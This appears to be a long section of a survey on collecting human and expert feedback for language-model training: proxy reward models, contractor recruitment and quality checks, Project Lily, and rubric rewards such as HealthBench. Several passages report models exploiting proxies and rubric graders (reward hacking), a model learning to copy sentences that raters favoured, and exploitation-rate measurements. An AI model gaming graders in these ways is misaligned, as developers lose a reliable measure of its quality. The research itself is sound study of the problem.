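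Training on comments also changed how the judge wrote. It used 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the judge trained on verdicts alone. Words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became less common.

The reward treats the contractor's comment as complete, so the judge's precision falls if it finds a real fault that the contractor missed. The judge can learn to match careful commenters, but the bonus doesn't reward it for finding more than they do. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba also warn that comments from one population may not suit another with different preferences.

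### Updating the reward model during training

A reward model learns from answers that people have already judged. As the language model improves, it writes answers unlike those, and the reward model becomes easier to exploit. Experts can correct the reward model with new comments, but they have limited time to write them. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, looked for ways to use these comments sparingly. They considered tasks where an expert can still tell good work from bad, but can read only a small share of what the model produces.

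Their basic procedure uses a cheaper "proxy" reward model between rounds of expert feedback.

1. Train the language model against the proxy's scores.
2. Have the expert grade a small sample of answers at regular intervals, and stop when the expert's scores fall significantly. This is the point of over-optimisation.
3. Collect new comments and scores from the expert on answers by the current model.
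4. Use them to update the proxy.
5. Resume training, and repeat.

The study used two tasks. In the first, Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, wrote short stories of about 1,000 words. In the second, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 read proposals for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment for each. Larger Anthropic models stood in for the human expert, Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Claude Opus 4.5 for the plans. They wrote a detailed critique of each piece and scored it out of 100. The proxy was the same model that was being trained, so it was much weaker than the expert.

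Ye and Benton first trained each model directly on the expert's scores, which would be impractical with a human expert. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. They then measured how much of this gain the cheaper methods recovered:

share recovered = (score reached − starting score) / (best score − starting score)

A method that raised the story score by 31 points would recover about 80%.

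| How the proxy learned to grade | Stories | Experiment plans |
|---|---|---|
| From the expert's grading instructions alone | 8% | 39% |
| From rubrics based on the expert's gradings | Up to 35%, with about 50 times fewer expert gradings | About 35%, with about 30 times fewer |
| From training on the expert's comments and scores | About 80%, with up to 20 times fewer, or 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

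To write each rubric, the expert model read ten example gradings and drafted instructions for the proxy. Ye and Benton generated many such rubrics and kept the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's. Every 50 training steps, they had the expert grade 100 new answers to detect over-optimisation. Most of the expert's work went into choosing rubrics and making these checks. Only the first round of updates helped much for stories, and for plans the rubrics did no better than the original instructions.

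Training the proxy worked better. The proxy learned to reproduce the expert's whole response, including the critique, the reasoning about the score and the score. Because these proxies were harder to exploit, Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals of 250 to 800 steps instead of waiting for over-optimisation. The method needed thousands of expert gradings before it began, since training on too few made the proxy agree with the expert less than it had before training.

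"Twenty times fewer" gradings can still be a lot of work. The rubric method used about 3,000 expert gradings for stories, about 50 times fewer than direct training, so direct training must have used around 150,000. A twentieth of that is 7,500. At 20 minutes per story, a human expert would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work.

Ye and Benton also tested whether the comments themselves mattered. They trained a proxy to predict only the expert's scores, using as many gradings as the proxy that had recovered the full gain. The language model began to exploit this proxy within 200 steps, and did so again after every update. However, the scores-only proxy was trained without comments and also didn't write a critique before giving a score, so either change could have made it easier to exploit.

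In another test, the researchers kept the comments but removed the scores. The proxy read an expert's comment on a story and wrote its own grading, including a score. The researchers discarded gradings that mentioned the comment, then trained the proxy to produce the rest without seeing the comment. This worked as well as training on comments and scores together, and recovered about 80% of the gain. If the result holds for human experts, they may not need to come up with precise marks out of 100.

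Collecting fresh comments in later rounds also mattered. Ye and Benton restarted training from the original Qwen3-8B using proxies from different rounds. The proxies from the second and third rounds could recover the full gain, but the first-round proxy, which had learned only from the original model's stories, could not. Choosing which answers to send to the expert made little difference. The rubric-based proxies learned as much from random answers as from those on which the proxy's scores varied most or disagreed most with the expert's.

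A developer would like to know in advance whether a proxy is good enough. Ye and Benton derived an approximation for the effect of one small training step:

change in the expert's score ≈ η × average of (A_expert × A_proxy)

Here η is the step size, and each A is an answer's score minus the average score for answers to the same prompt. If the expert rates two stories at +10 and −10 and the proxy rates them at +5 and −5, both products are 50 and training should help. If the proxy's two ratings are swapped, both products are −50 and training should do harm.

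The approximation was useful for choosing between similar proxies, but it often predicted improvement while the expert's scores were falling, possibly because problems such as incoherence or runaway length can cause a sudden collapse. Agreement with the expert at the start therefore can't replace checks during training.

No human expert took part, which is the largest gap in the evidence. Claude Opus provided both the feedback and the final scores, so the results show that a small model can learn to satisfy a larger one, but not that people would prefer the stories or learn more from the experiments. Opus was somewhat inconsistent, and its scores for the same work typically differed by four or five points. Human experts may vary more, disagree with one another, write shorter comments and leave out some of their reasons. Another language model's critiques may also be easier for a proxy to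 imitate than a person's, particularly when both models come from the same developer, as Haiku and Opus do.

Ye and Benton acknowledge that the stand-in simplifies real preferences. They also ran each method only once or twice, on two tasks. Their results support training reward models on comments as well as scores, but the savings may be different when people give the feedback.

### Do models do what comments ask?

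A comment is of little use if the model doesn't use it. *Seq@K* (Yen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 16 recent models revise their work after feedback. Its measure, also called Seq@K, is the share of tasks that a model solves within K attempts when it receives feedback after each failure. The usual measure, Pass@K, gives a model K separate attempts without feedback.

On 30 tasks that required following complex instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved half within five separate attempts and all within five attempts with feedback. The feedback listed which of the grader's requirements each answer had failed, so it revealed part of what the model needed to pass. Across 26 combinations of model and test, the gain from extra attempts without feedback was almost unrelated to the gain with feedback. Using feedback well therefore seems to be partly a separate ability, and a developer can't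 infer it from a model's ordinary test scores.

The researchers also checked whether 842 revisions did what the feedback asked. Of these, 44% addressed all of the feedback, 34% addressed some of it and 22% addressed none. On coding tasks, Qwen3 Coder Flash resubmitted exactly the same code in 48% of its revisions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never did.

Other revisions changed something but left the mistake in place. In one task, GPT-5.2 had to act as an adviser on side jobs and decline unrelated questions. When a user asked whether AI made painting irrelevant, it answered instead of declining. After feedback on this mistake, the model kept its argument and changed only the job it recommended, from painting at live events to pet portraits, then to commissions. It failed all five attempts for the same reason.

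Claude Opus 5.5 made these labels by judging whether each revision had followed the feedback, and some of the revisions were by other Claude models. Claude Sonnet independently labelled a sample of 165 and agreed 80% of the time, though less often on tasks that required specialist knowledge. The feedback came from graders, critic models and code tests, so the figures don't directly show how models respond to human comments. They do suggest why imitation learning from language feedback needs to select among several revisions, since training on all of them would include many that hadn't followed the feedback.

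A revision can address all of the feedback and still fail by breaking something that was right before. For example, a model might add the bleeding warning but remove the advice to see a doctor. Yen and colleagues found this problem particularly on tasks with many requirements. Checking only for the requested change would miss it, so whoever selects revisions for training has to judge the whole answer again.

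The content of the feedback also makes a large difference. On the specialist tasks, models that tried again without feedback eventually fixed 36.5% of the requirements they had first failed. The figure was 34.4% when they were told only that they had failed, 36.8% when they received critiques from a model that didn't know the grading criteria, and 73.8% when the critic knew the criteria. Criticism was no better than another attempt unless it gave the model information it needed. The pharmacist's comment "this reply is unsafe" may therefore help little more than a failing mark, whereas naming warfarin and the bleeding risk tells the model what to add.

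## How is feedback collected from people, step by step?

Developers usually collect feedback in batches. They choose a set of prompts, have one or more models answer them, and send the answers to contractors with instructions. They check the contractors' judgements, train on them, and begin another batch with the improved model. OpenAI worked out much of this routine between 2019 and 2022, after its researchers trained a model in an early project and it learned something they had not wanted.

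### An early failure

In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained models to summarise news articles and posts from the discussion site Reddit, using up to 60,000 human choices for each task. Contractors working through Scale AI read a text and picked the best of four summaries. Under their instructions, which were only a few lines long, a good summary was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the text. The researchers also supplied about 100 example comparisons of their own.

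Contractors preferred the model's summaries to those written by people for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. However, the model was mostly copying whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. A program that simply returned the first three sentences beat the model on 55% of the posts and 60% of the articles.

Ziegler and colleagues offered two explanations for why contractors preferred copied text. The first is that the instructions told contractors to penalise inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, and a copied sentence is usually accurate. When the researchers checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from the model that copied, 26 and 29 were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model trained only to imitate human summaries. But accuracy alone doesn't explain why contractors preferred copied text to summaries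 written by people. The second explanation is that some contractors may have looked mainly for copied sentences, because this is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. If so, they weren't judging what the researchers wanted them to judge, and the reward model learned to favour copying as well.

Such problems were hard to catch because contractors judged new summaries while the model was still training, and the system retrained the reward model 19 times as their choices arrived. By the time Scale AI identified a contractor whose work was poor, the reward model might already have learned from it. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that data quality had limited their results, and planned to collect future data in separate batches to leave time to check each one.

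Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this at OpenAI the following year and supervised contractors much more closely. They used 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries, about as many judgements as before, and this time checked that copying did not account for the results. Contractors preferred the largest model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time after an adjustment for length. The closer supervision may not be the only reason for the better results, because the new models were also up to nine times larger and the researchers had changed parts of the training.

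### Choosing the prompts

The developer chooses the prompts, which determine the situations in which the model will receive feedback. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts from Reddit forums that a general reader could understand, and only those whose human-written summaries had 24 to 48 tokens, so that length would affect the judgements less. This left 123,169 posts. The forum filter made the contractors' work easier, but it meant that nobody judged summaries of specialised discussions.

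To train InstructGPT, OpenAI wanted prompts that gave instructions, but customers of the original GPT-3 seldom sent any. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* describes how contractors wrote the first ones. Some were any task the contractors could think of, some included several worked examples, and some were based on what people applying for access to OpenAI's models said they wanted to do. OpenAI used these prompts to train an early version, offered it on a public test page called the Playground, and then used the prompts that people typed there.

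OpenAI removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and took no more than 200 from any one user, so a few heavy users could not dominate the data. It also filtered personal information out of the training prompts. It told Playground users in a recurring notice that it might train models on their data.

Taking prompts from real users seems to have made a large difference. OpenAI trained two other versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, public collections of language tasks. Contractors compared their answers with those of a version trained only on OpenAI's own demonstrations, and preferred the FLAN version's answers 30% of the time and the T0 version's 27%. The public collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can score, such as classification and questions with short answers. Such tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing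 and brainstorming made up about 57%.

### Writing the instructions

Stiennon and colleagues openly defined a good summary by their own judgement. They hired contractors because they couldn't make enough comparisons themselves, and the instructions had to convey which summaries the researchers would have chosen.

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They had a small number of contractors do the same, and discussed the cases where people disagreed. They then wrote instructions for a larger group, listing six qualities in rough order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, brevity and matching its style. They admitted that they had no firm rules for trading one quality against another, and told contractors they would learn this through practice and feedback. The instructions also included a glossary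 of Reddit slang, a worked example and answers to questions the first contractors had asked.

Each kind of text needed its own instructions. For news articles, the researchers told contractors to care less about whether sentences flowed, because the human summaries had originally been bullet points. Otherwise, contractors might have marked those summaries down for their format.

Some questions also require knowledge that contractors don't have. OpenAI at first asked InstructGPT's contractors whether each answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because they had to speculate about how someone might use the answer. It instead asked narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

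Contractors might also consider a pleasing but false answer helpful. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic therefore told its contractors that "lying isn't helpful" and that they should reward only answers that were both helpful and honest. The researchers presumed that this instruction was why their models became somewhat more honest, but they did not report testing it by itself.

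### Recruiting and trial tasks

In Ziegler and colleagues' project, Scale AI decided which contractors were good enough, and its customers did not see the details. Stiennon and colleagues made this decision themselves. They recruited through Upwork, Scale AI and another labelling company, Lionbridge, and paid every recruit to complete trial tasks using the same set of summaries. After some of the comparisons, recruits immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid by the hour rather than by the comparison, which gave contractors less reason to rush.

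InstructGPT's contractors had to judge a much wider range of requests, some on controversial or sensitive subjects. OpenAI wanted people who were alert to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful answers, so it tested applicants for these abilities and hired those who did well. Surge AI had helped OpenAI collect demonstrations and comparisons from contractors for an earlier project, *WebGPT* (2021), on answering questions using a web browser, according to the paper's acknowledgements.

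Anthropic assessed its contractors less formally, and only the roughly 20 most prolific, who had produced about 80% of its data. It looked at how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, but did not measure whether they agreed about which replies were better. The researchers conjectured that people who wrote well and held more interesting conversations would also be better judges. Conversation quality was easy to assess by reading, but a person who converses well can still miss a serious error in a reply, such as a dangerous drug interaction.

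Selecting contractors who agree with the researchers can select for the researchers' mistakes. If the researchers believed that ibuprofen was safe with warfarin, their trial tasks would screen out a pharmacist who knew it wasn't and keep contractors who shared the mistake. Even a sound test narrows the range of opinion. OpenAI acknowledged that its method had aligned InstructGPT with the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its contractors and researchers, rather than with human values in general.

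### The labelling screen

Stiennon and colleagues built their own website to collect feedback. A contractor first read the summaries without the post and wrote down what each one seemed to mean. This step exposed ambiguities that the contractor might have missed after reading the post, when it is easy to fill in what a vague summary leaves out. The contractor then saw the post and marked a nine-point scale to show which summary was better and how confident they were. They could also explain the decision or report a problem with the question.

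In InstructGPT's evaluations, contractors rated each answer overall from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about its faults. OpenAI asked them to skip prompts where the user's intention was very unclear.

At Anthropic, contractors talked with the model and chose between two of its replies. They usually picked the more helpful and honest one, but in red-teaming, where people try to provoke bad behaviour, they picked the more harmful one. The developer has to keep the two kinds of data apart or reverse the red-teaming choices, because a reward model trained on both unchanged would learn to reward some harmful replies.

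The form of a contractor's answer affects how well a developer can check it. Ziegler and colleagues first asked for scores from 1 to 10, which can carry more information than a choice. But good contractors often used the scale differently from each other, and their scores drifted as the model changed and they got used to its new output. When most scores were 7 or 8, a contractor could pass the quality checks by giving those scores to almost everything.

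Even choices between summaries were hard to check, because a contractor often had to weigh one summary's inaccuracy against another's poor grammar. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking people to describe a problem with a summary or correct it. Two people may disagree about which fault is worst but still agree that both faults are real. Comments may therefore be easier to check than preferences, which is another reason to collect language feedback.

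### Checking and combining judgements

Scale AI checked its contractors with gold questions, which are tasks with known answers. To make them, it had a few trusted contractors judge many tasks and kept those on which several agreed. It then mixed these into other contractors' ordinary work and removed people who did badly on them. How often a contractor received a gold question depended partly on how confident Scale AI already was in them.

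The gold questions had two limitations. They were tasks on which trusted people agreed, so they were probably easier than average and may not have shown how well a contractor handled close calls. They also used texts from the original model. As training changed the model's writing, the ordinary tasks began to look different from the gold questions, and an attentive contractor could have noticed which ones were tests.

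Checking also costs money, because developers don't train on the answers to gold questions and they throw away the work of contractors who fail. According to Ziegler and colleagues, these unused labels can easily outnumber the useful ones in a short project, although a developer can spread the cost by keeping good contractors for later projects.

Stiennon and colleagues gave most comparisons to one person, but 10% to 20% of each contractor's items came from a shared pool. This let the researchers calculate agreement rates (the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict) and show contractors where they disagreed. The researchers sometimes judged the same items themselves. They also answered contractors' questions in a chat room, held office hours and occasionally discussed disagreements on video calls. They dismissed the contractors who performed worst.

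A developer can also ask several people to judge the same comparison and take the most common answer. When Stiennon and colleagues did this with three contractors, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. If each contractor had a separate 72% chance of agreeing with the researchers on every comparison, the chance that at least two of three agreed would be

0.72³ + 3 × 0.72² × 0.28 = 0.81

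or 81%. The actual gain was about half as large, perhaps because the same difficult comparisons mislead everyone.

Three judgements of one comparison cost about as much as one judgement each of three comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per comparison because this covered more material. They also found that the reward model became less accurate when they left out choices that contractors had made with low confidence, and did not improve when they left out the contractors who agreed least with the researchers. Unreliable judgements can therefore be worth keeping if they are right more often than not, at least when many others offset their errors.

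### Training and the next batch

Once the checks are finished, the developer trains the reward model. The way the training program groups the judgements affects how well the model learns. In a ranking of nine answers, each answer appears in eight pairs. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, InstructGPT's reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. It did better when the program processed all the pairs from the same prompt at once.

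The developer then trains the language model against the reward model and sends samples of its new answers to contractors. Stiennon and colleagues trained each new reward model on all the comparisons they had collected so far, which came to about 10,800 for the first model, 41,900 for the second and 47,100 for the third. They had no systematic plan for which models' summaries to include in each batch, and chose what seemed best at the time. New answers help to keep a reward model accurate, but most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from models that OpenAI had trained only on demonstrations.

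The group of contractors can also change between batches, as members gain experience and new people join. To detect this, Stiennon and colleagues included the same comparison in most batches, between summaries from their original model and summaries written by people. Neither source changed, so if contractors began to favour one more often, their standards must have shifted. The results stayed roughly constant. Without such a test, a developer could mistake a change in the judges for an improvement in the model. In a 2022 paper, Anthropic said that the way it managed contractors may have complicated its assessment of "online training", which used fresh data from successively better models.

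Someone also needs the power to stop the process. In one of Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the model was supposed to continue stories cheerfully, and the instructions told contractors to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what contractors had marked lowest. The same error reversed the penalty for drifting from the original model, which kept the output fluent. The model soon produced only explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and discovered this only after training had ended. They suggested letting any contractor stop the training, as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to halt the production line.

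### Collecting feedback for evaluation

Evaluation uses many of the same steps, but the developer has to keep the training process from influencing the result. Ziegler and colleagues warned that it was "perilous" to have the people who trained a model also judge it. The model could score highly because it had learned to please those people, even if they had rewarded the wrong things, as had happened with the team's own copying model.

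OpenAI hired a separate group of contractors to judge InstructGPT. They came from the same vendors as the first group but did not take the screening test. The two groups had similar preferences, so the test probably had not selected people with unusual tastes.

OpenAI split InstructGPT's training and test prompts by user because a random split could have put near-copies of one person's requests in both sets. It also worried that prompts written for InstructGPT would put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so it ran a second comparison on prompts that people had sent to GPT-3 and got much the same results.

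Developers often take more care over each judgement when evaluating a model than when training it. Ziegler and colleagues showed the outputs of competing models in random order, so contractors couldn't identify a model by its position. They had three people judge each item and used the majority judgement. Stiennon and colleagues kept low-confidence choices in their training data but left them out of the data they used to choose between reward models. One wrong judgement among 60,000 training examples does little damage, but errors in a smaller test can make the worse of two models look better.

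### How the early projects compare

| Project | Who judged | How the developer or vendor chose them | What they produced | How much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Freelancers working through Scale AI | Results on gold questions | Choices of the best of four texts | Up to 60,000 choices for each summarisation task |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Contractors from Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge | Speed and agreement with researchers in paid trial tasks | Comparisons on a nine-point scale | 64,832 comparisons |
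| InstructGPT, 2022 | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | A screening test on harmful answers and the preferences of different groups | Prompts, demonstrations and rankings of four to nine answers | Demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for 33,000 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Crowdworkers, paid contractors recruited online | Quality and variety of the most prolific workers' conversations | Conversations and choices between two replies | About 80% of the data came from roughly 20 people |

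The early projects relied on small groups whom the researchers could get to know. Later ones have been far larger. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 had more than 7,000 contractors, too many for a research team to discuss disagreements with each of them on a video call.

### Project Lily

In September, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an article for the technology news site 404 Media, that hundreds of contractors were reading real ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI and rating and critiquing the replies. OpenAI called this work Project Lily. Cox had seen leaked internal documents and some of the users' prompts.

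IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* gives more details from the investigation. A contractor reads an excerpt from a conversation and summarizes what the user was trying to do. The contractor then critiques several versions of ChatGPT's reply and rates each from 1 to 7. Writing the summary first makes the contractor think about the user's aim before judging the replies, much as Stiennon and colleagues had people interpret a summary before they saw the post it summarized.

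Much of the guidance concerns tone. Contractors are told to mark down flattery, too many emojis and stock "AI-speak", and to favour restrained, professional language. They also mark down replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as human. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* gives examples from the instructions: ChatGPT may write "I found some information", but not "as a chef, I like to..." or "I know what that's like".

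Contractors flag obvious mistakes but do not otherwise grade factual accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware, which infers that OpenAI probably has other teams to check it. A contractor on this project might therefore give a high mark to a calm, concise reply that leaves out the danger of taking ibuprofen with warfarin.

The recruiting firm Crossing Hurdles finds some of the workers and Mercor handles payment, IBTimes Australia reports. One contractor described the work as repetitive, said it paid more than $50 an hour, and complained that the guidelines changed often and sometimes contradicted one another. This is only one person's account. If the rules on emojis did change between two batches, the same reply could earn a 6 in one and a 3 in the next. A reward model trained on both would learn a mixture of the two rules unless OpenAI recorded which version each contractor had followed.

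The project also raises privacy questions. Contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI runs conversations through a program called Privacy Filter to remove names, addresses and other identifying details. OpenAI acknowledges that the program can miss some, particularly in short conversations. Contractors also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include past interests and sometimes a location. The summary helps them work out what the user wanted, which InstructGPT's contractors had to infer from the prompt alone, but it also makes the user easier to recognise. In some conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they told it secret.

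By default, OpenAI may use chats from the Free, Plus and Pro versions of ChatGPT to improve its models, but not chats from business and education accounts. Users can turn this setting off, but IBTimes Australia notes that doing so does not protect earlier conversations. When Cox asked where OpenAI told users that people might read their chats, the company did not answer, but after publication it pointed to a help page that mentions human review. Tom's Hardware found that the notice was at least two years old, so OpenAI had already disclosed the practice, though in a place few users were likely to see. One person who works with the prompts told Cox that users probably wouldn't imagine a contractor analysing their conversations.

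This may also be a legal question in the European Union. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. The court held that when an organisation collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it, even if the recipient could not identify them. Constantin takes this to mean that OpenAI would still have this duty if it removed usernames. That leaves open whether a help page is enough to fulfil it.

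Other developers also have people review conversations. Anthropic told 404 Media that it does so only for users who have turned on a setting called "Help improve our AI models", and that it removes account identifiers first. Google says in its privacy information for the Gemini chatbot that "humans may review some saved chats".

OpenAI's papers from 2020 and 2022 explained how the company chose contractors, what it asked them to do and how much data they produced. Project Lily's guidelines became public only because someone leaked them. The leaked material does not specify which model OpenAI is training, according to *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, The Insider's Russian-language report on the investigation. Outsiders therefore can't compare the model's behaviour before and after the training to see whether the contractors' work made ChatGPT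 less flattering.

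## How does an expert's judgement become a test that can be used thousands of times?

Training a model can take far more judgements than one expert has time to make. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 20,000 medical prompts and sampled 16 answers to each, so one pass through the prompts would produce about 320,000 answers. A cardiologist who spent ten minutes on each answer would need about 27 years of full-time work to judge them all.

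A reward model can extend an expert's judgements to more answers, but it needs many comparisons and gives no reasons for its scores. Since 2025, developers have increasingly used rubrics. The expert lists once what a good answer to a question must contain, and a grader model checks every answer against the list. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes this as a standard way to train models on tasks whose answers a program can't check.

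### Scoring an answer

Each criterion in a rubric describes one thing that a grader can mark as met or not met. Its weight is the number of points it carries. Criteria for things the answer should do have positive points, and criteria for mistakes have negative points. A common formula is

score = points earned / maximum points, or 0 if the result is negative

The maximum is the sum of the positive points. Suppose a builder in England broke a contract in March 2021, and the client discovered the fault in 2023. She asks how long she has to sue. A lawyer might write this rubric for the memo that answers her:

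| Criterion | Points | Memo A | Memo B | Memo C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says that the time limit is six years | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Counts from the breach, not from its discovery | 4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives the deadline as March 2027 | 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Advises the client to start a claim before the deadline | 3 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Says that negotiating with the builder stops the clock | −6 | No | Yes | No |
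| **Score** | | 12/15 = 80% | 2/15 = 13% | 15/15 = 100% |

According to Memo B, the client has until 2029. She could lose her claim by following that advice, yet the memo still earns 13%. Memo C gets a perfect score even though it relies on a court decision that does not exist. A lawyer who looked up the case would reject the memo, but the grader has no reason to deduct points because this rubric has no criterion about citations.

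Some tests can give no credit to an answer that is partly right. On Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, one serious factual mistake, such as a made-up citation, reduces the main score to zero, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical test with 30 criteria for each case, gives no credit to answers that meet too few of them.

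Because scores are cut off at zero, a memo that earned only the −6 would score 0 instead of −40%, the same as a blank page, although it could do the client more harm. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prevent this tie by giving credit for each mistake that an answer avoids and dividing by the total of all the weights, ignoring minus signs. The harmful memo would then score 0 and the blank page 6/21, or 29%.

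### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, is the best-known test of this kind. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians who had practised across 60 countries helped to develop it, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. The conversations fall into seven themes, and the rubrics' criteria cover five aspects of quality.

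*ClinConsensus* describes how OpenAI used one grader model, GPT-4.1, and afterwards compared its verdicts with those of physicians. Mahmoud and colleagues compared newer graders' verdicts with those of medical and science experts. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 79 and 81 out of 100 on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. Human experts agree with one another about as well on such criteria.

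A model with a good average score can still give dangerous answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that the best models' average scores had doubled within a year, but their performance fell by a third in the worst case. They were still unreliable at recognising emergencies and asking for missing information.

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional, which tests models' answers to clinicians' questions. It has 525 cases and adjusts scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026). Difficult cases are about 3.5 times as common in the test as among the 15,079 candidates OpenAI chose from, according to the abstract reproduced by Wizwand, a site that collects test results. In about a third of the cases, physicians had tried to make a model fail.

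OpenAI also asked physicians to answer the questions themselves. Working in their own specialties, with unlimited time and web access, they scored 43.7. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a version for medical work. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 63.4, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 60.9 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.1, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

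These scores measure how closely written answers match a rubric, so they don't establish that the models are better doctors. A physician writing to a colleague may score lower by leaving out points that both of them know. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, in Becker's Physician Leadership, notes that OpenAI built the test and ran its own models on it. However, OpenAI chose cases that its recent models found difficult, which should have lowered their scores.

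### Training on rubric scores

A developer can use the same kind of score as a reward. In the usual procedure:

1. An expert or a language model writes a rubric for each prompt.
2. The model in training writes several answers to the prompt.
3. A grader model decides which criteria each answer meets.
4. A program adds up the points, and the total becomes the reward.
5. The training algorithm makes answers that scored above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable.

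The last step works only if the scores differ. If all 16 answers to a prompt score zero, the model learns nothing from them. A rubric therefore needs some criteria that the model sometimes meets already.

Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI tested this method in medicine and science on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, rather than experts, wrote most of the rubrics from reference answers, with 7 to 20 criteria in each. The researchers gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, avoiding common mistakes 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3.

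Researchers tried two ways of using a rubric. In one, a program added up the weights of the criteria that an answer met. In the other, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The second method worked better overall. Compared with training on marks given without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

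In a separate experiment, the researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested on 1,000 others.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from a grader without a rubric | 23.9% |
| Marks from a grader with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
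| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written by physicians did no better than rubrics a model wrote from a good answer. An expert might therefore save time by writing or approving one answer and letting a model turn it into criteria. When the model wrote rubrics without such an answer, they did barely better than grading against a reference answer with no rubric.

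The HealthBench gain is hard to interpret because GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both during training and in the main evaluation, so the trained model may have learned to write answers that score well with that particular grader. The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller but more convincing, because those questions have known answers.

Rubrics can also supplement rewards that a program calculates. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise false reasoning in mathematics even when the final answer is correct and a program would give it full marks.

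### How models exploit rubrics

Long training against a rubric can produce over-optimisation, just as training against a reward model can. Mahmoud and colleagues, also at Scale AI, studied two causes. A grader can give an answer credit it hasn't earned, or it can apply the rubric correctly when the rubric omits something important.

To measure the grader's mistakes, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. The three newer graders that they had tested against experts formed a panel, which took no part in training. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated

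exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected / weight of all newly credited criteria

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, grading mistakes made up a growing share of what the model appeared to learn in each interval, rising from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. The difference also showed in HealthBench scores. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini, the weaker grader, scored best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

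The mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. The pharmacist's rubric for the question about warfarin can illustrate them:

- A criterion required several things, and the grader accepted some of them. The answer warned about bleeding but didn't suggest asking a professional.
- The grader credited something that the answer never said. It inferred a warning about bleeding from "take care with painkillers".
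- The grader accepted something merely related. The answer mentioned an upset stomach instead of bleeding.

Splitting a compound criterion in two should help with the first kind of mistake. The other two kinds are harder to prevent. Both graders made all three kinds in similar proportions.

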